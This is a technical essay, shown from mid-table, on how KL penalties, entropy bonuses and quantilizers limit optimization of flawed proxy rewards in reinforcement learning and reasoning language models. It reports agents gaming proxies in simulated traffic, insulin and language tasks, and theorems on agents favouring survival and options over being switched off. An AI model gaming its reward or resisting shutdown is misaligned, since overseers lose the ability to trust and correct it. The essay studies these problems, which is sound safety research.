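| KL, λ = 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 0% |
| KL, λ = 0.2 | 91% | 1% | 7% |
| Chi-squared plus KL, λ = 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 0% |

A KL penalty weak enough to let the agent make good use of the reliable part of the reward also lets it pursue the mistake. Huang and colleagues prove that their penalty lets the agent compete with any policy that the data cover well. The proof assumes bounded rewards and addresses errors that come from too little data, not harms that the human judges never noticed. A likelihood cap doesn't repair a bad imitator either, since a cap of 20 allows the car's 5% chance of taking the footpath to rise to 100%.

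Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a guarantee that covers any kind of error. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. If each gain is in units of its reward's standard deviation under the base, then

true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If r = 0.8 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, but a proxy gain of 0.5 doesn't guarantee any true gain. In tasks with many steps, the divergence in this theorem compares the states and actions that the two policies visit, not just their choices in each state.

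They also compared penalties on the agent's choices in five tasks where the proxy was known to mislead. In the traffic task, for example, the proxy was average speed, and an agent without a penalty learned to block the slip roads so that cars on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
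| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 |
| Language model trained on preferences | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 |

These results are the best evidence for the penalty. Without it, every agent did much worse than the base, and with it none did noticeably worse. The choice between KL and chi-squared made little difference here. However, each entry uses the value of λ that gave the highest true reward, which a designer with only the proxy couldn't identify. The studies that found the penalty ineffective compared it with early stopping or tried a few small values of λ. Together, the experiments suggest that a well-chosen KL penalty can prevent a collapse, but that choosing it well requires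 some access to the true reward.

### What to measure in a given system

For a particular system, the designer could train policies to several divergences from the base policy and have people score samples from each, including the outputs that the proxy rates highest. If the human scores are still rising at the divergence the designer plans to use, the proxy's errors are small enough that optimizing it still improves outputs on average. Scoring the proxy's highest-rated outputs would also measure the tail of its error directly, whereas the tests on Starling measured only the tail of the proxy's scores.

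Averages can't rule out a rare disaster, but likelihood ratios can help. For any number c,

P(disaster) ≤ c Q(disaster) + P(ratio above c),

where P is the trained policy, Q is the base and the ratio is P(x)/Q(x) for the agent's whole output. The first term covers disasters whose ratio is at most c, and the second covers all the rest. Training programs already compute these ratios for the KL penalty. If 30,000 samples from the trained policy include no ratio above 100, the last term is below one in 10,000 with 95% confidence. A base rate of one in a million then keeps the disaster below two in 10,000.

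A policy 10 nats from its base can't pass this test, because its average log ratio already corresponds to a factor of 22,000. The designer would have to accept a bound above 2% or train the policy less.

The base rate is harder to establish. Confirming a rate of one in a million takes about three million samples without a disaster. These must come from the base model, not the people it imitates, and from the kinds of situation the agent will face. The second requirement is impossible to meet for the unprecedented events in Cohen's theorem.

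## Does it matter whether the reference is uniform or trusted?

Checking a trusted base policy can take millions of samples, and the result holds only for the situations sampled. A uniform reference avoids this work because nobody relies on it to behave well. Many researchers who use a uniform reference never mention it. They add an entropy bonus and regard it as a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The bonus also rewards the agent for having options, which can change what it does over many steps, so a designer can't switch from an entropy bonus to a trusted base just by changing the reference Q.

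### The payment inside an entropy bonus

Let n(s) be the number of actions available in state s. Rearranging the formula for the divergence from a uniform distribution, and adding up the steps, gives

λ Σ H(π) = λ Σ log n(s) − λ Σ KL(π||uniform),

where the sums run over the states the agent visits. An entropy bonus is therefore a KL penalty with a uniform reference plus a reward of λ log n(s) for every state visited. In practice that reward is a constant, and the two objectives agree, only if every state offers the same number of actions and every episode has the same length.

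Levine meets this condition because he assumes a fixed number of steps and a single set of actions. His claim that a uniform prior loses no generality also holds outside that setting if the modeller adds all of λ log Q(a|s) to the reward at each step. For a uniform reference, this means subtracting λ log n(s) in every state, a term people tend to drop as a constant.

Suppose an agent with four actions and λ = 0.1 can either stop now and hand in finished work for a reward of 10, or continue for 100 steps that earn no reward. With an entropy bonus, acting at random for those 100 steps is worth 100 × 0.1 × log 4, or about 13.9, so the agent continues. It would continue even if each step had a small negative reward. With a KL penalty, the agent hands in the work, because the penalty never contributes more than zero, whatever the reference.

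With continuous actions, the entropy bonus can be negative. At soft actor-critic's usual target of −1 nat per action dimension, a robot with six joints and λ = 0.1 loses 0.6 units of reward per step, or 60 over 100 steps, which gives it an incentive to end the episode early. The bonus also depends on the units used for the actions. If an engineer records torques in units a tenth as large, the entropy of the same behaviour rises by 2.3 nats per joint per step. A KL divergence stays the same, as long as the engineer also converts the reference to the new units.

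### One road with ten names

Suppose the commuter has two equally fast roads, one of which passes the school. Her map lists the school road as ten routes that differ only in which lane she uses. With an entropy bonus over the listed routes, each of the 11 entries gets the same probability, so she passes the school on 91% of mornings instead of 50%. These 10-to-1 odds are the same at every temperature. To restore even odds at λ = 1, the other road would have to be 2.3 minutes faster.

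Ortega and colleagues show how a reference can prevent this. When an option x splits into finer options y, the agent divides the old reference probability among them and gives x the soft value

U(x) = λ log Σ Q(y|x) exp(U(x,y)/λ).

If the school road has a reference probability of one half, each of its ten lanes gets one twentieth. The lanes are equally good, so dividing the road into lanes doesn't change its soft value, the sum Z, or the average number of draws in their rejection sampler. They call this property independence from granularity, where granularity is how finely the options are divided.

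A KL penalty doesn't automatically have this property. If its reference is uniform over the 11 entries, the commuter again passes the school 91% of the time. So the duplicated road tests the choice of reference, while the stopping problem tests whether the agent receives the extra λ log n(s).

Dividing the probability correctly requires treating the ten entries as one road. A reference estimated from behaviour does this automatically, because how often the commuter takes the school road doesn't depend on how many lanes the map lists. A designer who starts from a uniform reference has to decide what counts as one action, and the agent's behaviour depends on that decision.

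### Options as a source of value

The extra reward accumulates as the agent plans ahead. Suppose an agent with an entropy bonus and no other reward chooses between two rooms and will spend ten steps in the one it picks. One room offers two actions at each step and the other offers four. If actions have deterministic results, the soft value of a room is λ times the log of the number of possible action sequences. There are 1,024 sequences in the first room and about a million in the second, so the agent chooses the second room 1,024 times as often as the first. If a KL penalty with a uniform reference replaces the entropy bonus, the agent chooses each room half the time.

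Rubén Moreno-Bote and his collaborators regard this preference as the purpose of behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals try to make the fullest use of the paths open to them, and seek food only because they need energy to keep moving. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. An agent that follows it maximizes

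E Σ γ^t [λ H(action) + β H(next state)],

where γ is the discount factor and β sets how much the agent values unpredictable results of its actions. They prove that a weighted entropy of this kind is the only measure of occupancy that is smooth, gives more credit to less likely paths and adds up over the parts of a path.

The simulations testing the principle mostly used β = 0. The comparison agents earned a reward for each step they stayed alive. In most tests they also took random actions, at a rate chosen so that they survived about as long as the entropy-seeking agents.

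| Simulation | Entropy-seeking agent | Survival-seeking agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms, each with food in a corner | Visited the whole arena unless food was scarce | Stayed near one food source most of the time |
| Mouse avoiding a cat | Lured the cat round an obstacle in both directions about equally | Went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits |
| Cart balancing a pole | Swung the pole from side to side | Held the pole nearly upright |
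| Four-legged robot | Walked, jumped and spun over long distances | Made short excursions and often hardly moved |

The entropy-seeking agents didn't always act randomly. In the four rooms, an agent low on energy headed for food with little or no variation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained the robot using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero, and it went directly to food when it was in danger of starving.

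With β above zero, the agent also valued randomness that it didn't produce. In one test, it could open or close a fence around a pet that wandered at random. The agent kept the fence open about half the time at β = 0 and nearly all the time at β = 1. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, though the agent would value any other unpredictable object in the same way. In another test, a higher β drew the agent to a room where its moves had random results. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get from that room to food.

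*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) suggests that maximum-occupancy agents appear to pursue goals because long-term occupancy keeps them from taking the most random action at each step. Mylonas (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, extends the principle to agents that can't observe everything. These agents switch between seeking food and exploring, depending on their energy and beliefs.

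### How much of this is survival in disguise?

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues present their theory as reward-free, and define an external reward as one that depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. By the identity above, an agent with β = 0 maximizes such a reward, λ log n(s), minus a KL penalty for departing from uniform behaviour. In the four rooms with λ = 1, a living agent on open floor has nine actions and receives a reward of 2.2 per step, while a dead agent has one action and receives 0. Fewer actions are available near a wall, so the reward in a corner is only 1.4, even if the corner contains food.

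The drive to survive therefore depends on how the programmer labels the actions. If the dead agent had nine labels that all meant "do nothing", it could choose among them at random and collect 2.2 units per step forever. A living agent can't collect more, and it sometimes has to give up randomness to reach food, so it would have no reason to eat.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that under a KL penalty, an agent with a uniform reference and no reward is indifferent between living and dying, because it can act uniformly in either state without incurring a penalty. They consider this the opposite of what they want from a theory of behaviour, but it is an advantage for a designer who wants to be able to switch a system off.

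Empowerment, another theory of motivation without external reward, avoids the labelling problem. An empowerment agent seeks states where its actions carry a lot of information about what happens next, and ten action labels that lead to the same result carry no more information than one. But the empowerment agent that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated only alternated between the middle of a room and the food.

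### Option-seeking without an entropy bonus

Agents may also seek options because most goals are easier to reach with more of them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a version of this for many agents that don't fully maximize. Seeking power here means moving to states from which an agent could do well at a wide range of goals.

Their example is the video game Pac-Man, in which the player can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways, and in four of them the best outcome requires survival. An agent that chooses each outcome with probability proportional to exp(utility) favours survival in the same four cases, surviving with a probability of at least 99% in each.

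The general theorem covers any rule whose choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes. Suppose one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, as the two fruits contain two copies of death. Then for any utility function, at least n times as many of its rearrangements lead the rule to favour the larger set as the smaller one. The result holds for maximizers, minimizers, satisficers and quantilizers with a uniform base, so it comes from counting outcomes rather than from how hard the agent optimizes.

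"Most" here means most rearrangements of a utility function. Designers don't pick utility functions at random from these rearrangements, so the theorem doesn't give the probability that a real system will seek power. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking system.

Their theorem covers the Gibbs policy when the reference is uniform over outcomes. In a deterministic world without discounting, maximum entropy reinforcement learning fits this case if we count each complete path as an outcome, because the agent takes each path with probability proportional to exp(total reward/λ). A KL penalty with a uniform reference at each step differs because it also weights each path by the probability that an agent acting at random would take it.

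For example, suppose an agent with λ = 1 can either end the episode or enter a state with ten further endings. One of the 11 endings carries a prize of 1 or a penalty of 1, and the rest are worth nothing. The table shows how many of the 11 possible placements make the agent more likely to continue than to stop.

| Objective | One prize | One penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy bonus | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
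| KL penalty, uniform over actions at each step | 10 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

The entropy-seeking agent adds up the ten endings, so it always continues. The other agent averages them, so it continues if they probably include a prize and stops if they probably include a penalty, although its preference is slight when the prize or penalty is among the ten. The second column doesn't follow the pattern in the theorem, so the theorem can't extend to every Gibbs policy, even among those whose reference is uniform at each step.

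A trusted reference can reverse the tendency. Suppose an agent can be switched off or complete one of two tasks, with utilities of 10, 5 and 0 assigned to these outcomes in some order, and the trusted policy accepts being switched off 90% of the time and does each task 5% of the time. At a temperature of λ = 5, being switched off is the most likely outcome under the Gibbs policy in all six arrangements of the utilities. At λ = 1, it is the most likely outcome in only two, the same as with a uniform reference. A trusted reference therefore protects against option-seeking only while the temperature is high enough relative to the range of utilities.

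This protection also makes the agent less useful. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms are more retargetable, meaning that changing the reward redirects them to a different outcome. At λ = 5, no rearrangement of these utilities makes the agent more likely to do a task than to be switched off.

### When each reference is the better choice

A uniform reference is the natural choice when nobody knows what good behaviour looks like. Engineers building a new kind of robot may have no gait to imitate, and a poor demonstration could keep the robot from finding better gaits. Entropy also helps an agent keep several promising strategies open while it learns. If the number of actions and the length of the episode are fixed, as in many benchmarks, the extra reward for having more actions available is a constant and does no harm. If they vary, the designer can subtract this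 reward, λ log n(s), at each step and still encourage randomness.

A trusted reference is better when the reward omits things that people already take into account, such as the school on the commuter's route. But it also reproduces people's faults, and a designer may have only a learned imitation of their behavior, which has errors of its own.

A reference based on habit heavily penalizes new options. If a bypass opened last week and has a probability of one in a million under the commuter's habitual reference, the penalty for always taking it is 13.8 minutes at λ = 1. With a uniform reference over four roads, the penalty is 1.4 minutes. A reference that is 90% habit and 10% uniform gives the bypass a probability of 2.5% and a penalty of 3.7 minutes. However, it also gives at least 2.5% to every other road, including any she had good reason never to use.

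### An experiment to separate the effects

Switching from an entropy bonus to a KL penalty towards a trusted policy changes both whether the agent is rewarded for having more actions available and what the reference contains. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues came close to isolating the first change by comparing entropy-seeking, survival-seeking and KL-penalized agents in the four-room environment, with nine actions available in every living state. Fixing the number of actions removes the preference for open floor over corners, but the entropy bonus is still 2.2 units per step higher for living than for dying. The task also had no trusted reference.

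A fuller experiment would train three agents on a task with a flawed proxy reward. One would have an entropy bonus, one a KL penalty with a uniform reference, and one a KL penalty with a reference estimated from people's behaviour. The experimenter would tune λ so that all three earned the same average proxy reward on the original task, then hold λ fixed and change one thing at a time. The theory predicts these results.

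| Change to the task | Entropy bonus | KL, uniform over labels | KL, trusted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent prolong the episode for no reward | Longer episodes | No incentive to prolong | No incentive to prolong |
| Give one action ten labels | More of that action | More of that action | No change |
| Add a harm that people avoid and the proxy ignores | No protection | No protection | Some protection |

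The difference between the first and second agents measures the effect of rewarding options, and the difference between the second and third measures the value of what the reference contains. A fourth agent, with the trusted reference plus a reward of λ log n(s), would test whether rewarding options can draw an agent away from trusted behaviour. If its episodes were much longer than the third agent's, designers who add an entropy bonus on top of a trusted reference would need to subtract the λ log n(s) term.

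## Should the softness last, or fade as the agent improves?

An experimenter can hold λ fixed, but a designer has to decide whether it should change as the agent learns, gets a faster computer or takes on harder tasks. The six readings imply different answers.

| What the penalty is for | What λ reflects | When λ should fall |
|---|---|---|
| Price of control | Noise and the cost of effort | When the system becomes less noisy or effort costs less |
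| By-product of inference | The modeller's choice, or uncertainty about rewards | As the agent learns the rewards |
| Aid to learning | Whatever trains best | When the policy is good |
| Cost of deliberation | Scarce time and computing power | When computing becomes cheaper |
| Hedge against error | The size of the errors to guard against | When those errors shrink |
| Tie to trusted behaviour | Distrust of the proxy reward | When the proxy improves |

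If an agent is only getting smarter, λ should fall according to the third and fourth rows. According to the last two, it should stay the same, because a smarter agent can have the same flawed reward as before.

### Same behaviour today, different behaviour later

Suppose two self-driving cars take over the commuter's choice of route, with her habits as the reference and minutes saved as the reward. Both follow the Gibbs policy at λ = 1 and take the track on 15 mornings in 100. The first car is soft because its slow computer runs out of time before comparing the routes properly. The second is soft because its designer doubts the figure for minutes saved on the track and so chose λ = 1.

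Both cars then get a computer that needs a third of the resources for the same deliberation. The first car's temperature falls to 1/3, and it now takes the track on 97 mornings in 100, while the second car still takes it on 15.

| What the track really does | First car, minutes saved | Second car, minutes saved |
|---|---|---|
| Saves three minutes | 2.92 | 0.63 |
| Loses ten minutes | −9.66 | −1.31 |

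The first car does better on average only if the chance that the figure is wrong is below about 22%, and the new computer doesn't affect that chance.

Before the upgrade, a tester could not distinguish the cars using any record of their choices, but could vary their computing time. If a car's choices become less random with more computing time, at least some of its softness came from a shortage of time, and that part may not last.

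### What a fixed temperature loses

Softness also has a cost when the reward is correct. Take a single choice among n actions with a uniform reference, and let U* be the highest reward. The Gibbs policy P maximizes the penalized objective, so it scores at least as well as a policy that always takes the best action, whose divergence from uniform is log n:

E[U] − λ KL(P||uniform) ≥ U* − λ log n.

Rearranging gives a limit on the loss of reward:

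U* − E[U] ≤ λ [log n − KL(P||uniform)] = λ H(P) ≤ λ log n.

With three routes, a uniform reference and λ = 1, the commuter loses 0.35 minutes, and the bound is 1.10 minutes. The bound grows slowly with the number of actions. With a million actions it is 13.8λ, and the largest loss any set of rewards can cause is about 10.5λ.

For other references, log n becomes log(1/Q(a*)), where a* is the best action. The loss can be much larger, since the reference may give the best action very little probability. With habit as the reference, the bound is 4.6 minutes at λ = 1, and the commuter actually loses 2.37 minutes. Losses add up over repeated decisions, so the bound over T steps with n actions each is Tλ log n under a uniform reference.

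Halving λ halves the bound, so any schedule that takes λ to zero eventually removes the bias. With four actions, a λ of 0.007 is low enough to come within 0.01 of the best reward.

The agent shouldn't lower its temperature λ faster than its estimates improve, or it will commit to actions because of noise. Suppose that after k trials, its estimate of the difference in value between two actions has a standard error of σ/√k. This error shifts the log odds in the Gibbs policy by about σ/(λ√k), so setting λ = σ/√k keeps the shift near 1. With σ = 2, λ is 0.2 after 100 trials and 0.02 after 10,000, and the bound on the loss falls from 0.14 to 0.014. The automatic tuning in soft actor-critic instead raises or lowers λ to hold entropy at a target.

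A designer can also cool an agent by replacing the reference with the latest policy after each update. This has the same effect as lowering λ, as in the commuter's three updates. A developer who regularly resets a language model's reference to the current model is therefore running a cooling schedule, even if the λ setting never changes.

### Language models that lose entropy early

Engineers who train language models to reason usually worry instead that the softness disappears too soon. They use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models this way, without a KL penalty, and tracked the average entropy of each model's choice of next token. The models came from four families and had 0.5 to 32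 billion parameters.

In every run the entropy dropped steeply at the start and kept falling towards zero, while accuracy rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over runs of 2,400 steps, the first 200 steps brought 73% of the loss of entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. By step 800 both figures were above 90%. Accuracy R and entropy H fitted the curve

R = b − a exp(H),

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. Once entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than b − a. Using only the first 36 steps, the team predicted the accuracy of the Qwen2.5 models over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about 1 percentage point. Three different training algorithms gave the same curve.

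The fit doesn't prove that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy, since a model that learns to favour its correct answers will show both. Cui and colleagues don't claim the curve is universal, because researchers who used other models or data from older policies saw different patterns.

Their explanation of the fall is more general. An action's advantage is how much better it does than the policy's average. In a small update, entropy changes in proportion to minus the covariance between the actions' log probabilities and their advantages, so it falls when likely actions have the higher advantages and rises when unlikely ones do. When the commuter updated her policy three times, starting from her habit, its entropy went from 0.36 nats to 0.86, then to 0.78 and 0.16. It rose at first because the best route was one she rarely took. In Cui's runs the covariance was positive for most of training,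 since the models mostly earned reward for answers they were already likely to give.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that the loss of entropy also depends on the limits on each update, the use of data from older policies and the diversity of the training problems. It links severe entropy loss to poor calibration, where the model's confidence is a bad guide to its accuracy. In a practitioner's account, *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

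Too much entropy can also hurt learning. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) describes policies that become so random that noise overwhelms the learning signal. Engineers therefore try to keep entropy within a range during training, as one would expect if softness is a temporary aid to learning.

### Recipes with and without a KL term

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, drops the KL penalty towards the starting model. The team argues that a model learning long chains of reasoning can move far from where it started, so the restriction is "not necessary". To avoid reward hacking, the team also replaced the learned reward model with a simple rule that gives +1 for an answer matching the correct one and −1 otherwise. On the trust reading, a more reliable reward would itself be a reason to lower λ, though the team doesn't make that argument.

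The recipe does try to preserve entropy by changing the limit on each update. Under PPO's usual limit of 20% per update, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while one with probability 0.9 has no effective limit. DAPO raises only the upper limit, which gives unlikely tokens more room to grow. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the full recipe scored 50 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. The team's first attempt scored 30 with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. But the recipe changed several things at once, so the 20-point gain doesn't measure the effect of dropping the KL term.

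Cui and colleagues use a KL penalty for a different purpose, to counter entropy collapse. Neither an ordinary entropy bonus nor a penalty towards the starting model had worked, according to a 2025 summary of their paper under the same title. They therefore tried penalizing only the tokens with the highest covariance, a method they call KL-Cov. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026), which uses KL-Cov for comparison, applies the penalty to just 0.02% of tokens. A related method, Clip-Cov, leaves some of the high-covariance tokens out of the update. verl's *Recipe* (2025), the documentation for the training software, gives average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

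| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with DAPO's higher limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

When GRPO had used up its entropy, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times as high. The larger model gained the most on the two AIME tests, about 15 points on each, and almost nothing on an easier benchmark where it already scored 84. These results support softness as an aid to learning, but they have little to do with trust, because KL-Cov penalizes change from the previous policy without limiting how far the model can drift from its starting point.

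Other teams keep a KL term but adjust it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) applies it to tokens whose entropy is already low, most strongly where the covariance is high. *SAGE* keeps the KL term to the starting model, on the grounds that removing it can let a model exploit flaws in the reward, but reshapes the reference so that the model tries less common lines of reasoning where several look plausible. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* reports that an explicit KL term raises entropy somewhat, so the evidence on whether an ordinary penalty helps is mixed.

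### Can the penalized objective itself favour collapse?

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that even perfect training with a KL penalty often leads to a narrow set of answers. Their argument follows from the ratio of two answers' probabilities under the Gibbs policy:

G(x)/G(y) = [Q(x)/Q(y)] exp([U(x) − U(y)]/λ).

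If the base gives two answers the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at λ = 0.001, a common setting, the better answer becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Answers with equal rewards keep the ratio they had under the base, so a correct solution that is 15 times rarer than another under the base stays 15 times rarer at every λ.

When answers differ in both reward and base probability, the temperature λ determines which one the agent prefers. In one simulation, an answer with reward 0.75 was 6.7 times as likely under the base as an answer with reward 1. The agent is equally likely to choose either at λ = 0.132. It prefers the lower-reward answer when λ is above that value and the higher-reward answer when λ is below it.

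*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) claims instead that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Its proof shows that the best policy gives every action some probability if the reference does. Both results are correct, but an action with probability 10⁻⁴³ is almost never sampled, so it doesn't make the answers more varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximizing expected reward and treats the KL term as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability, so that the policy settles on probabilities proportional to reward.

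The argument about ratios doesn't fully explain the collapse in Cui's runs. If all correct answers earn the same reward, the Gibbs policy is no more concentrated among them than the base model is, however low λ goes. With no penalty, a policy that always gives one correct answer scores the same as one that mixes many. If a problem has many correct solutions and the model ends up with nearly zero entropy, the training process must have caused much of the narrowing.

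GX-Chen and colleagues propose a small change to the reward. They pick the good answer z to which the base gives the highest probability, and set the reward of every other good answer y to

U(z) + λ [log Q(z) − log Q(y)].

Adding reward for good answers that the base model gives less often makes all good answers equally likely. If the base model gives answer z 30% of the time and answer y 2%, the extra reward for y at λ = 0.1 is 0.27. Reported results show better quality and more variety in language models and in models that design molecules.

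The change is risky where a trick that passes the test can earn as much reward as a real solution, because variety among high-scoring answers is useful only if the scores are right. If y is the trick, an ordinary penalty keeps it 15 times rarer than z, while the modified reward makes it just as common.

### Setting the limit from the proxy's reliability

None of these recipes sets λ according to how far the designer can trust the reward. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) proposes a way to do this for quantilizers. Taylor's guarantee lets designers choose q if they know the average harm under the base policy and how much harm is acceptable, but Gillen objects that they usually know neither. They can, however, test the proxy on held-out examples to bound its average error in ordinary situations. Gillen would calculate the degree of optimization from this generalization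 bound.

The simplest version uses a bound that Taylor had already studied. Let k be the largest average difference between the proxy and the true utility under the base policy. By the same reasoning as for harm, a quantilizer's average error is at most k/q. If the base's proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score of a quantilizer is 1 − q/2, and the true utility is at least

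1 − q/2 − k/q.

This guarantee is highest at q = √(2k) when k is at most 1/2. For larger errors, the best choice is q = 1, which is pure imitation.

| Average error k | Best q | Average proxy score | Guaranteed true utility | Largest rise in likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 2 times |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 5 times |
| 0.0002 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 50 times |

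The agent's ability appears nowhere in the calculation. It may optimize harder only when the designer has shown that the proxy is better.

Gillen's own version represents the proxy as a probability distribution over utility functions and looks for the policy with the best worst case. In his small constructed examples, that policy is sometimes a quantilizer. In others it also avoids the highest-scoring options, because the estimates there are too uncertain. Theoretical bounds can be very cautious. Gillen mentions one for a handwritten-digit classifier that allows an error of 16% when the real error is about 1.8%. In the table's formula, an error bound nine times too high makes q three times too large.

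Readers of the proposal raised several objections. One pointed out that almost any penalty, including the KL penalty, is the best response to some worst case, so the designer has to show that a method guards against the right errors, not just that it is optimal in this sense. Gillen agreed, and replied that his method guards against selecting overestimates, using a limit that designers can measure instead of guessing.

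Another reader thought the method would limit the damage from a flawed proxy but not eliminate it, and that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization. Gillen answered that the damage "should be constant" as the proxy improves and the agent optimizes harder. He added that a calculated q is somewhat harder to tamper with than one chosen by hand. In the post, he concedes that the method would limit an agent's abilities until people learn to specify values much better, which makes it tempting to bypass.

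The table supports the first part of his answer for errors that the bound covers, since the worst-case average error k/q falls from 0.25 to 0.01 as the proxy improves. But the last column rises. If the test examples contain no sign of a disaster that the base causes one time in a million, the quantilizer in the second row could cause it one time in 200,000, and the one in the third row one time in 20,000. Gillen acknowledges that generalization bounds provide little information about situations that never occur in training.

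Another objection is that a plan with many steps can be very unlikely as a whole even when each action is likely on its own. Gillen proposed sampling each action from the distribution over complete plans, given the earlier actions, and correcting any approximation by rejection sampling. He had not yet worked out how much the approximations would weaken the guarantee.

### Testing whether a fixed λ gives fixed protection

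The best argument for a fixed λ is that the Gibbs policy depends only on the reference, the reward and λ. A more capable agent gets closer to that policy but can't do better than it on the penalized objective. So if the Gibbs policy is safe, training for longer should do no lasting damage. But tests on weak agents can be misleading, because an agent that falls well short of the Gibbs policy may look safer than λ alone would make it.

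For short tasks, a designer can examine the Gibbs policy without building a capable agent. The rejection sampler from the theory of deliberation samples from this policy using only the base model and the reward, and people can then judge the accepted outputs. If rewards span a range R, each accepted output takes at most exp(R/λ) draws from the base model on average. This bound is about 22,000 draws for λ = R/10 and about 10¹³ for λ = R/30, so the check may be impossible at the low temperatures that many developers use.

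In practice, the reference and the range of rewards usually change as systems improve. Developers start from a stronger base model, give it longer tasks and connect it to new tools. Suppose the base model's scores are normally distributed. If a stronger base doubles their standard deviation from 1 to 2, the Gibbs policy's divergence from its base rises from 2 nats to 8, with λ fixed at 0.5.

A test would train increasingly capable models with the same proxy and the same λ, on tasks where models can cause a harm that people avoid but the proxy doesn't measure. At each capability level, the experimenter would compare how often the trained model and its base model cause the harm, and have people score the outputs with the highest proxy scores. A fixed λ gives fixed protection if the ratio of the trained model's harm rate to its base model's stays constant as capability increases, on both long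 and short tasks.

A second series would set λ from the proxy's error on held-out examples. If the harm grows with ability in the first series but not the second, the designer should adjust λ as Gillen suggests. If it grows in both, errors on ordinary examples poorly predict the errors a capable agent will find, and the designer would have to raise λ with ability or cap the likelihood ratio directly.
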